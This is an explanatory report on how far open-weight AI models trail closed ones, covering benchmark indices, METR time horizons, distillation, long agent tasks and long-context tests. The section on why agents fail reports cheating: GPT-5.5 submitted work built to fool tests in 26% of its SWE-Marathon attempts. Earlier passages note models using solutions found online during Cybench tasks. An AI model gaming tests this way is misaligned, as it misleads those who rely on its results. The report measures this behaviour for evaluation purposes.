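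In July 2026 K3 also nearly matched the best closed models on the Vals Index, scoring 74.7% against 75.1% for Fable 5 and 74.8% for Opus 5. But it ranked 18th of 76 models in medical coding and 33rd of 90 in mortgage tax, while Opus 5 ranked first in both. Ranks are a poor guide to the size of a gap, since many models can score within a few points of each other, but they show that the near-tie on the index did not hold in every field.

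The choice of index changed K3's estimated lag more than threefold. Scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where tests of agents and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on preliminary results. Raschka found that K3 was 95 days, or about three months, behind on the Progress Index when Moonshot released the model's weights.

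Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and formerly trained the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) for reporting Olmo's results without averaging them. This leaves readers without a single overall score, but it lets them see where each model is weak.

### Whether closed models are tuned to tests too

All of these mechanisms can also inflate a closed model's scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their agent tests, although users had a better experience with Opus 4.5. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) gives Google's Gemini 3 as a key example of a model with excellent benchmark scores but little relevance to the work people were using agents for.

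Closed models have also found answers online during a test. CAISI read transcripts of models attempting the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, and identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task using a solution posted online and one in which o3 did. It found no such case for DeepSeek's R1 models. Four cases are too few to change an overall ranking, but they show that a closed model's high public score needs the same scrutiny.

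A hard private test could favour closed models for reasons other than general ability. On PortBench, CAISI limited each model to one million weighted tokens, counting output in full and input at a fraction. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same result may run out sooner, and scaling01 considers K3 less token-efficient than US models. CAISI's scores don't show how GLM-5.2 would have done with a larger budget. But cost matters to users, so efficiency is arguably part of ability.

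CAISI also tested versions of the closed models that the public could not use, with the outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the closed models through cloud services, so its private tasks left its control only when it tested closed models. There is no evidence that the closed models' developers trained on those tasks.

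Faulty hosting is a less likely explanation for GLM-5.2's result. CAISI downloaded the weights, used Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME problems. But those questions are short, so the check could have missed a fault that appears only in long sessions.

PortBench also covers only one type of work. A closed developer whose customers often rewrite old programs may have trained its models heavily on that task, which would raise their PortBench scores more than their general ability. The best check is whether the gap recurs in unrelated private tests. The 17-benchmark study suggests that it often does, though K3's results on credit agreements are an exception.

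### Compute, environments and feedback

Training and research require computing power, and developers of open-weight models usually have much less of it than frontier developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Having less compute limits how many experiments a developer can run and how large a model it can train.

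Limited compute could explain why a model ties on some tests and trails on others if its developers concentrate that compute on the abilities that well-known benchmarks measure. Otherwise, less compute should make the model weaker in general. Whether developers do this is conjecture, because they do not publish how they divide their compute.

Copying other developers' methods closes part of the gap. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that knew exactly how to copy a new closed model would still have to train its own, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Meanwhile, closed developers keep improving their models and can copy any methods that open-weight developers publish.

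Access to training environments offers a more direct explanation for uneven results. Lambert reports that the leading US laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and that the companies following them, often in China, later buy the same material at a steep discount. Open-weight models should therefore catch up first on established tasks, such as coding, and trail longest on tasks for which closed developers have just started to buy training material. Lambert expects the longest delays in accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private. Catching up in coding is easier because GitHub holds vast amounts of public code.

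The evidence for this market is mostly hearsay. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert recalls that Chinese laboratories seemed to use surprisingly little outside data when he and Florian Brand visited in April, and says that reports of Chinese companies buying such data began to appear within months. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, cautions that the laboratories may have given them inaccurate information.

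Feedback from paying users may give closed laboratories another advantage. Programmers who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex give the developers of those products real problems and show which solutions they accept. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this the first clear technical area where closed laboratories can dominate, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Open-weight developers collect less of this feedback because many people run their models on other companies' computers.

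No one has publicly measured how much such feedback improves a model, and having few customers can help. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese laboratories do not have to serve a billion users, so they can put more of their compute into training. That advantage shrinks as they become popular. Demand for K3 was so high at launch that Moonshot paused new subscriptions.

### Distillation

Distillation now usually means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, ideally including its reasoning and tool use. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

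If distillation transfers only the abilities that the collected answers demonstrate, a distilled model could match its teacher on popular tests and fall short elsewhere. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models cut the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, an older mathematics test. Epoch AI infers that distilled models may be more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it also treats as distilled, often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall.

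Most of the similar unevenness in the small Qwen models' scores comes from measuring in percentage points. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH against R1's 97.3%, 49.1% on GPQA Diamond against 71.5%, and 55.5% on AIME against 79.8%. It looks nearly equal to R1 on MATH and far behind on the other two, but R1's advantage in the odds of a correct answer is similar on all three: 2.8 times on MATH, 2.6 on GPQA Diamond and 3.2 on AIME. MATH was too easy for the percentage scores to show how much the smaller model had lost.

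Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it. Developers could plausibly obtain enough data to do this. DeepSeek's experiment used about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Commentators disagree about whether distillation has become more or less important. Lambert and Brand think it helps most in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates worked examples, but the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, replies that a strong closed model can grade those attempts, so distillation matters more than before. Lambert objects that a large training run can involve tens of millions of attempts, and using Fable 5 or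 GPT-5.6 to grade each one would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. He also says that researchers who generate training examples have repeatedly found that the strongest model is not the best teacher.

Scaling01 proposes testing the idea on cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Closed models refuse many requests on those subjects, so outsiders cannot easily collect good answers, and models that depend on distillation should be unusually weak there. GLM-5.2 and K3 do trail by more in cyberattacks than in ordinary coding. But the cyber tests are also long and difficult, and less compute or fewer training environments would produce the same weakness.

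K3 is a poor example of a model built mainly by copying. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, but that model had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so its outputs could probably have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes that distillation from US models contributed little or nothing to K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from US ones.

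### Lambert's argument and its weak points

Lambert combines several of these mechanisms to argue that open-weight models will keep up on established benchmarks while closed models remain more useful for varied work.

Few people would dispute after K3 that open-weight developers are technically strong and have enough compute to keep pace on well-known tests. Lambert calls it naive to think that they owe their results only to overfitting, and is surprised that closed developers' far greater resources have produced such a small lead.

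Lambert also claims that Chinese open-weight laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable US ones, because they need to appear close to the frontier to attract investors and users. Users of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 complained that it seemed tuned to benchmarks, though Lambert notes that faulty implementation may have caused some of its odd behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar incentive, since they also compete for investors and advertise their scores. Nobody has measured whether the Chinese laboratories focus on benchmarks more than their US counterparts.

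The central premise is that closed models are more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores, in ways that current benchmarks miss. Lambert reports having to restart long sessions more often with open-weight models than with Claude or Codex. Brand found that K3 wrote simpler, more readable code than Codex but missed unusual cases that Codex then caught. For such work, Brand judged K3 to be about as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Those GPT models were only a few months old, so Brand's experience could reflect ordinary lag. A claim about qualities that no test captures is also hard to refute, and a few experts' impressions depend on their habits and on the software around each model.

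Finally, Lambert expects the most valuable work to move into specialised fields where data is private and user feedback matters more. Interconnects therefore predicts that closed models will dominate as assistants to knowledge workers, who constantly bring new problems, while open-weight models spread in repetitive automated tasks. Lambert admits that there is very little evidence yet about how open and closed models compare in these newer fields, and K3's mixed results on legal tests do not settle the question.

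Lambert expected the cost of training to widen the gap between open-weight and closed models, but that forecast has been wrong so far. In July 2026, Lambert cut the estimate of the gap from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. Interconnects offers two explanations: Chinese laboratories get more out of their money, and catching up costs less than inventing the next method. The lag has stayed short, with Raschka putting it at 95 days for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro when each was released. But these figures come from benchmark scores, on which Lambert expected open-weight developers to do well. They count against the forecast of a widening gap, but do not show whether K3.1 Pro handles unfamiliar work as well as a closed model with the same score.

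## Long tasks carried out by agents

The widest gap in Amazon's December comparison was on Ultra Long Horizon, a test of long jobs for agents. A long-horizon task is a single piece of work whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as writing a compiler. A series of separate short tasks does not count as one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems. It counts these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the problems between them. Debugging a complex system cannot be divided in this way, because each repair exposes a new problem and the next step depends on what has already failed.

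METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete, but an agent that runs all night may be stuck on something an expert would finish in an hour.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often have the skills for individual steps but struggle to carry out long sequences of them. If so, two models could tie on short benchmarks and still differ widely on long projects.

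### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human experts' working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To measure task length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

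The model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, usually six times, and reviewers look for successes that came from exploiting the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

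*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, meaning that it had a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, those two points imply a slope (β) of about 0.8 and a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

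These figures apply to METR's own tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier work. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, so someone who knew the code well might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability r, and any mistake ruins the task. The probability that it completes n steps is then rⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right finishes it 13% of the time. The chance of finishing drops to 50% at ln 0.5/ln r steps, or about 69 steps for the first agent and 34 for the second.

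Halving an agent's error rate per step from 2% to 1% doubles the length of task it can handle. But on a test of single steps, the two rates differ by only one percentage point, and the test would need more than 1,100 questions before that difference exceeded the margin of error. Floyd uses this arithmetic in *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon* to explain part of the gap between open-weight and closed models on long tasks.

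Agents can also fix their mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes on 2% of steps but fixes half of them leaves 1% uncorrected, so it does as well as one that gets 99% of steps right and fixes none of its mistakes. Two models with equal skill at each step could have very different time horizons if one checks its work better.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard and that mistakes are independent. Floyd objects that one wrong step often spoils the steps after it. Under the formula, the task fails at the first mistake, so later mistakes cannot lower the success rate. They matter because they make the first mistake harder to repair.

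METR's results do not fit the formula well. A constant error rate would make the 80% horizon about 32% as long as the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was only 18% as long. It would also give GPT-5 a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, whereas METR's curve gives 26%. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had roughly even odds on every task in that range, nearly all of them would have produced mixed results. Tasks of similar length evidently differ considerably in difficulty, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail however few careless mistakes it makes.

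A long run also gives an agent time to learn. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models, two of them open-weight (GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, on which human experts had spent an average of 57 hours. Agents could submit work during the run and get feedback from a hidden evaluation. The average scores of all five models rose along the same kind of S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. The curves do not rule out accumulating errors, because they show the best score so far, which cannot fall even if an agent later damages its own work. But agents did better by continuing than by starting afresh several times, which suggests that what they learned outweighed the mistakes they carried forward.

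### METR's results for open-weight models

METR tested six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in June 2025. The table compares each with a leading closed model from about the same date. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Open-weight model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Closed model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 2 (1–5) | 0.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 (9–35) | 3.2 |
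| Qwen2.5-72B (Sept 2024) | 5 (2–11) | 0.9 | o1-preview (Sept 2024) | 22 (11–40) | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 | o1 (Dec 2024) | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 | o1 (Dec 2024) | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (Mar 2025) | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 54 (28–89) | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 | o3 (Apr 2025) | 92 (46–169) | 20.4 |

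METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. The best of them, R1-0528, had a 50% horizon a third as long as o3's. The first closed model with a horizon at least as long as R1-0528's was o1, released 5.7 months earlier.

It is unclear whether open-weight models trail further on reliability. R1-0528 was 8.5 months behind at the 80% level, more than at 50%, but V3-0324 was 5.0 months behind at 50% and 3.6 months behind at 80%. The intervals are too wide for either difference to mean much.

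These lags are imprecise. R1-0528 would have been 11 months behind the closed frontier if its true 50% horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and six weeks behind if it were at the top. The uncertainty is somewhat smaller than that range suggests, because the models attempted the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set would have moved all their horizons together.

METR may also have underestimated the open-weight models. It spent about one working day per model finding a setup that brought out the model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models. A larger token budget probably would not have helped, except for Qwen2.5-72B.

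Equal ratios between time horizons do not always represent equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models, but above that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of DeepSeek's advance over Qwen was within the easier range, while the remaining threefold gap between R1-0528 and o3 was above it.

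### How far METR's data support a 4.4-month lag

In a 2026 report, Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. This lag is shorter than most estimates from private tests, and it is evidence against the view that open-weight models trail especially far on long tasks.

The figure agrees with the results from early 2025. The four DeepSeek models in the table were 3.0 to 5.7 months behind at the 50% level, averaging 4.3. But small differences in score can change these lags greatly. DeepSeek-V3's horizon was 15 seconds longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so its lag is measured from the release of the next closed model, o1-preview, and comes to 3.5 months. If V3's horizon had been slightly shorter than Sonnet's, the lag would have been 6.2 months.

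The data also includes very few open-weight models. After the six in the table, METR's log lists only two more, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, added in August 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on 6 October 2026 that the log's latest update was from 8 May, so METR's horizon data still included no open-weight model released in 2026. Mozilla's report covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. By then, METR's newest result for an open-weight model was about eight months old.

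When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. It left some out because they had been far from the frontier when they were released (METR, 2026). This is reasonable for tracking the best models, but it removes the data needed to measure how far behind the others are.

Meanwhile, closed frontier models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3 in April. By early March 2026, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the interval is so wide partly because there are few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them are guesses. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant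 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, again describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

This ceiling affects leading models first. METR could still measure an open-weight model with a horizon of a few hours and identify which closed model it had caught up with, but could not measure how much further the best closed models had advanced.

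Errors in the human times matter less when comparing models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that plausible systematic errors could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor leaves their order, and therefore the lag, unchanged.

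### GLM-5.2 on three tests of long projects

Newer open-weight models have been tested on much longer tasks than METR's. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) contains 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a C compiler in the programming language Rust. In another, it builds a working copy of the chat service Slack. Each attempt has a time limit of between two and ten hours, and the agent gets credit only if the finished work meets every requirement.

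FrontierSWE consists of open-ended engineering projects that take from hours to tens of hours. In PostTrainBench, an agent must improve small language models by training them further on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* lists the scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Marathon | FrontierSWE | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.0 | 75.1 | 37.2 |
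| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 13.0 | 74.4 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 72.6 | 28.4 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 1.0 | 30.5 | 20.1 |

The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) describes these as Z.ai's own evaluations, but according to the footnotes reproduced in FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*, outside testers ran them: Abundant AI for SWE-Marathon, Proximal for FrontierSWE, and PostTrainBench's own team. Abundant AI also created SWE-Marathon, and Floyd quotes the same scores from the test's public leaderboard.

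On SWE-Marathon, GLM-5.2 completed half as many projects as Opus 4.8, a difference of 13 percentage points. If each model made the usual five attempts at each task, or 100 in all, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points. The true margin is probably wider because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, although comparing the two models task by task could narrow it. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5, so the large gap is with Opus 4.8 and not with closed models in general.

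Results on FrontierSWE and PostTrainBench are more favourable. GLM-5.2 came within one point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE and within three on PostTrainBench, and it beat GPT-5.5 on both. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranks it first on PostTrainBench, though Z.ai's own figures put it second. The article also reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 specifically for long-running agent tasks.

Scoring may explain some of the disagreement. The FrontierSWE figures are "dominance" scores, which rank models against each other rather than give the percentage of projects completed. On PostTrainBench, an agent scores higher the more it improves the small models, so partial progress counts. On SWE-Marathon, an agent that passes 95% of the tests for a compiler gets no credit. If Opus 4.8 finishes slightly more of each project than GLM-5.2, it could pass far more often under SWE-Marathon's all-or-nothing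 rule while scoring about the same on the other two benchmarks.

The near-tie on FrontierSWE had also disappeared by December. In Amazon's comparison, which used version 2 of the test, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by about 40 points. GPT-5.5 scored 9.3, compared with 72.6 in June, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. GLM-5.3 had pulled well ahead of GPT-5.5, but new closed models were well ahead of both.

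### Why agents fail at long projects

Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 526 failed attempts at SWE-Marathon. In 42% the agent submitted work that did not function, in 31% it ran out of time, and in 15% it tried to cheat. In most of the rest it stopped too early. GPT-5.5 found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526, which fits the idea that noticing and repairing errors matters a great deal. However, an AI grader that already knows an attempt failed may readily conclude that better checking would have caught the fault.

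Agents also got stuck repeating themselves. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 42% in attempts with little repetition to 3% in those with the longest runs of identical commands. In Moonshot's Kimi Code, it fell from 10% to zero. Repetition could cause failure by using up time, but an agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it.

Cheating rates did not follow the split between open and closed models. GPT-5.5 submitted work designed to fool the tests in 26% of its attempts, Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 in none. The test's defences caught every case the researchers identified.

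The harness could account for part of the gap between older open-weight models and closed ones. Desai and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 only in a shared harness, but they also tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in those companies' own products. The shared harness produced 63 of the 83 timeouts they audited. GLM-5.1 could also take in only about 200,000 tokens at once, compared with a million for GLM-5.2. The jump from 1% to 13% between the two versions may therefore reflect changes in the setup as well as better planning or fewer mistakes.

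### Large gaps in score and short lags in time

GLM-5.2's 13% on SWE-Marathon is close to what its results on shorter tasks would predict. On CAISI's run of SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 had 2.2 times GLM-5.2's odds of success. The same ratio on SWE-Marathon would put GLM-5.2 at 14%. The compounding formula predicts only 6%, if SWE-Marathon projects are just longer strings of the same kinds of step. Predictions based on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of code repair on which Z.ai reported a narrower gap, are 17% to 20%. The margin of error on GLM-5.2's score is about 7 points, too wide to determine which rule is right, but the score can be explained without a special weakness on long tasks.

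Scores on long tasks were rising so quickly that a model one release behind could complete half as many projects. GLM-5.2 scored 13% on SWE-Marathon, and Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, scored 16%. Unless an earlier closed model had also reached 13%, GLM-5.2 was about two months behind on this test.

The same caution applies to Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon, where Ergo trailed far behind Fable 5.2 but beat GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation. The clearest sign that open models lag further on long tasks comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind when attacking whole simulated networks than when tested on separate skills.

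Floyd predicted that through the end of 2026, the best open-weight model would trail the best closed one by at least ten points on SWE-Marathon or whatever replaced it as the standard long test. But in Moonshot's own July run, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, although Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. In Amazon's December results, which fit the prediction better, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 38 points on FrontierSWE and by 52 on Ultra Long Horizon.

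## Using a long context, as opposed to accepting one

A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle at once, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and, for an agent, the results of earlier commands. By 2026 the leading open-weight and closed models had windows of about the same size. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and a million each for Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek's V4 models. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

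A large context window only means that a model accepts long inputs. Its effective context length is the longest input on which it still meets a stated standard of performance. This depends on the test and the standard, so a model can have several effective lengths.

### Four abilities that tests often run together

Using a long input involves at least four abilities:

- **Finding a marked passage.** Somewhere in a long novel, a tester inserts the sentence "The code for the blue locker is 4417" and asks for the code for the blue locker.
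- **Finding a passage that shares no words with the question.** The text mentions that Maria's flat overlooks the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks which character lives in Paris.
- **Combining scattered facts.** The input is twenty annual reports, and the question is in how many years the company's debts grew faster than its sales.
- **Tracking a changing state.** A warehouse log records hundreds of moves, and the question is where crate 12 is now. Every entry about the crate was true when someone wrote it, but only the last one gives the answer.

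Success at the first predicts little about success at the others. The locker question repeats the wording of the hidden sentence, so the model can find that sentence by matching words. The Paris question also requires the model to know where the Eiffel Tower is and to notice that this is relevant.

Errors also compound when a question needs many facts, as they do over the steps of a long task. Two models that find any given fact 99% and 95% of the time would look almost equal on the locker question. But if a question needs twenty facts and misses are independent, the first model would find them all 82% of the time and the second only 36%.

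Z.ai's GLM-5 scores 97.7 on RULER, a test made mostly of simple synthetic tasks, but 71.1 on MRCR, 66.2 on AA-LCR and 64.5 on LongBench v2, according to Wizwand's *Long-context Language Modeling on Composite Suite*. The scores differ partly because some questions would be hard at any length. Human experts scored only 53.7% on *LongBench v2* when they had 15 minutes per question.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) separates difficulty from length by making its synthetic tasks harder while keeping them at 128,000 tokens. It tests three closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and three open-weight ones (GLM-5.1, MiniMax 2.7 and Qwen 3.5 397B). Several closed models and some open-weight ones did well on the easiest versions, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder.

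### From RULER to AA-LCR

RULER, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2024, made effective context length a standard measurement. Its 13 tasks cover retrieval, aggregation, multi-hop tracing and question answering, according to *Token Sparse Attention* (2026). In a tracing task, the model follows a chain of variables in which each takes its value from the one before.

RULER averaged a model's scores on 13 tasks at 4,000 tokens, 8,000 tokens, and so on up to 128,000. It defined the model's effective length as the longest input on which that average was above 85.6%, the score of Meta's Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. A small difference in score can change a model's effective length. Z.ai's small GLM-9B model, which had a 128,000-token window, averaged 85.35% at 64,000 tokens and missed the cut-off for that length by a quarter of a point.

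RULER's retrieval questions largely repeat the wording of the hidden text, which makes it easier to find. NoLiMa (2025) instead uses questions that share almost no words with the passage that answers them. It counts a context length as effective if the model scores at least 85% as high as it does on very short inputs. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, so its effective length on NoLiMa was below 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

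OpenAI's MRCR makes retrieval harder by using near-duplicates. According to Chroma, a database company, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several similar requests, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times and the model must return the third poem, so it has to keep track of order as well as topic.

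Fiction.LiveBench tests how well models understand stories. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, and the answers depend on the order of events, what each character knows, and facts that the text only implies. The benchmark uses versions of each story cut to several lengths, all keeping the details that matter, so the same question can be asked about a short version and a long one.

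AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, is closest to office work. Its 100 questions each require combining information from several real documents, such as company reports or legal papers, totalling about 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that people got 40% to 60% of the questions right on their first attempt, but that at least one person answered each question correctly.

### How recall falls with length

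Eight-needle MRCR offers the most detailed comparison by context length. The table combines OpenAI's published scores, as reproduced by CodingFleet, with DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro, which Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) summarises. All scores are percentages.

| Input length in tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
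| 4,000–8,000 | above 82 | 98.1 | 97.3 | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | above 82 | 90.0 | 90.5 | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | above 82 | 83.1 | 86.0 | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | above 82 | 87.5 | 79.3 | 59.2 | 84.9 |
| 256,000–512,000 | – | 81.5 | 57.5 | – | – |
| 512,000–1 million | 59 (at 1 million) | 74.0 | 36.6 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

Every model with scores at several input lengths does worse on long inputs, but some decline faster than others. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on inputs up to 64,000 tokens, yet GPT-5.5 scores twice as high in the longest range, a difference that a comparison at 64,000 tokens alone would not show.

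The effective lengths also depend on the standard. At 80%, GPT-5.4 is effective to 128,000 tokens, V4-Pro to at least 256,000 and GPT-5.5 to 512,000. At 55%, V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both reach a million, while GPT-5.4 stops at 512,000.

On the longest inputs, V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 but beats three other closed models, including GPT-5.4, which was less than two months old when DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. The comparison may slightly understate V4-Pro's relative performance, because its 59% is for inputs of a million tokens, while OpenAI's figures cover inputs from 512,000 tokens up. However, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported a score of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens in mid-March, so V4-Pro was at least five weeks behind.

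These scores come from different companies, and the settings may not match. Opus 4.7 scores less than half of what the older Opus 4.6 does. Either Anthropic's newer model is much worse at this task, or the two tests ran the models differently.

DeepSeek avoided part of this problem by running two closed models itself for its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On a measure it calls MRCR 1M, Opus 4.6 scored 92.9, V4-Pro 83.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.3. All three scores are well above the models' eight-needle scores at a million tokens, so MRCR 1M probably includes shorter inputs or tests with fewer needles. The three models rank in the same order either way.

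High MRCR scores may also reflect training on similar tasks. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), mentions adding a small amount of MRCR-like data, with variations on OpenAI's format, to the model's training. Closed developers could do the same without disclosing it.

Not all closed models score well, either. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports 91.5% on MRCR for OpenAI's Sol but 41.3% for OpenAI's cheaper model, Luna. That gap is much larger than the one between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6.

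### Reasoning over many documents

Open-weight models match closed ones on AA-LCR. In August 2025, Qwen3 235B scored within about two points of the leader, OpenAI's o3, and the margin of error on each score was about nine points. By mid-November 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7%, followed by StepFun's Step 5 Preview at 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 86.3%. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was in the top three.

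K3's lead over the best of those companies' models may be due to chance, since a score near 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra a day or so later. But the result is strong evidence against a general weakness in open-weight models at this kind of reading. It comes from an independent tester and agrees with Moonshot's comparison on an earlier version of AA-LCR, in which K3 led GPT-5.5 by 0.4 points and Fable 5 by 4.7. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because K3's score is 14 points higher in the newer set.

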